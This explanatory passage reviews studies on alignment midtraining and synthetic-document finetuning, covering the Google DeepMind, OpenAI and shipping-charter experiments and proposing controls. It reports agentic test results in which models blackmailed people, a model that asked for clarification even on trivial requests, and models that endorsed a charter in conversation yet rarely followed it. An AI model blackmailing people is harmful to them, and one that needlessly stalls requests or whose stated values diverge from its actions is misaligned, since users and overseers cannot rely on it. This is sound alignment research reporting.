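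Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more mixed results with Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved behaviour on all the alignment tests, while fine-tuning on documents improved it on most of them. Early models trained on documents could name the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers also wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was sensible on its own, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when someone wanted to know what 1+1 is.

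### OpenAI's largely negative result

OpenAI tested documents written by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, who had pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on extra text about AI (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). Text about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect remained after post-training.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to extend this to a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose a good action. A second trained on the same number of documents in which the AI systems choose a bad action, and a third skipped this training. All three then learned to reason about maths, code and other questions, without safety training.

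As expected, the version trained on the good documents did best on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, and the version trained on the bad ones did worst. According to OpenAI, such effects tended to disappear with reasoning training. On more realistic chat tests, these two versions mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained without documents. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three versions didn't differ significantly.

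The bad documents are somewhat like flipped labels, since they cover the same subject but show the opposite behaviour. If the models had simply copied the behaviour described, the two sets should have pushed them in opposite directions. On one chat test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the bad documents even led to better behaviour than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model, and that this mattered more than what happened in the scenarios.

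That would be evidence for an association between topics. But a model could also understand a story about a malicious AI and treat it as a warning. A better reversal would keep the approving tone and change only the behaviour the text recommends.

### Do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in almost every important respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
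| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Discussions of the constitution, and stories | Fictional scenarios about AI |
| Later training | Conversations that follow the spec | General chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness in some runs | Reasoning about maths, code and other questions |
| Main result in agent tests | Harmful behaviour fell to 5–7% | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | No significant difference on average |

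OpenAI's result is consistent with that of Li and colleagues, who also found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by relevant conversations. It is harder to reconcile with the fall in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues saw after only general chat training. The two results still partly agree. In OpenAI's blackmail test, which it counted as a chat test, both versions with documents did substantially better than the one without, and the good documents did better than the bad ones.

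Nobody has yet repeated one of these experiments while changing only the documents or only the later training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues come closest in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They use an invented task in which a model chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter with seven clauses or by picking the most profitable crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one approach or the other. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same choice.

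When the two approaches conflicted in the test, the copies followed their documents 90% of the time for the charter and 92% for profit. This confirms the cheese result in a much larger model. But replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other approach reduced these figures to 13% and 46%. The model that now followed the charter only 13% of the time still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

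The documents' effect also depended on the kind of later training. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34% with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable crew anyway. OpenAI's reasoning training could similarly have changed what its model did without changing what it knew about the documents, but OpenAI didn't check this.

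### The controls that would test meaning

The shipping task also provides the best evidence that a model can act on the content of a document, not just on a general association between topics. Baines and colleagues invented the task's rules and terms, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining, and they left two of the seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% after reading unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-weight Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. A general association between ships and charters wouldn't be enough for a model to work out which crew a particular clause requires.

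However, some of the documents contained examples of the two clauses in use, and the models could have learned from those. When Baines and colleagues replaced these examples with the same amount of general description, the improvement shrank in both models. Descriptions seem to teach a model something about how to act, but less than examples do.

None of these studies seems to have scrambled the documents, reversed the reasons in them or replaced their key terms with codes. All three controls would be fairly easy to add to the cheese experiment. For example, researchers could shuffle the words within each document, which would keep the topics together but remove most of what the text says about them. If the model still came to prefer cheap art, then seeing the topics together would be enough to produce that preference.

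Researchers could reverse the reason by writing that the assistant likes cream cheese *although* it is affordable, and would prefer it to be expensive. A model that used the explanation should then have no preference for cheap art, or even prefer expensive art. If the model still preferred cheap art, it might have overlooked "although" but still be able to use simpler explanations. De la Fuente and Conmy cite 2026 research in which models similarly didn't learn negations from their training data.

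Explaining the cheese preferences in the documents by "K1" instead of affordability would test a different part of the result. The model would have no way to tell which paintings are K1, as long as the researchers also removed prices and other clues that could define the code. Any remaining preference for cheap art would have to come from the cheeses themselves, which a model may already associate with low prices.
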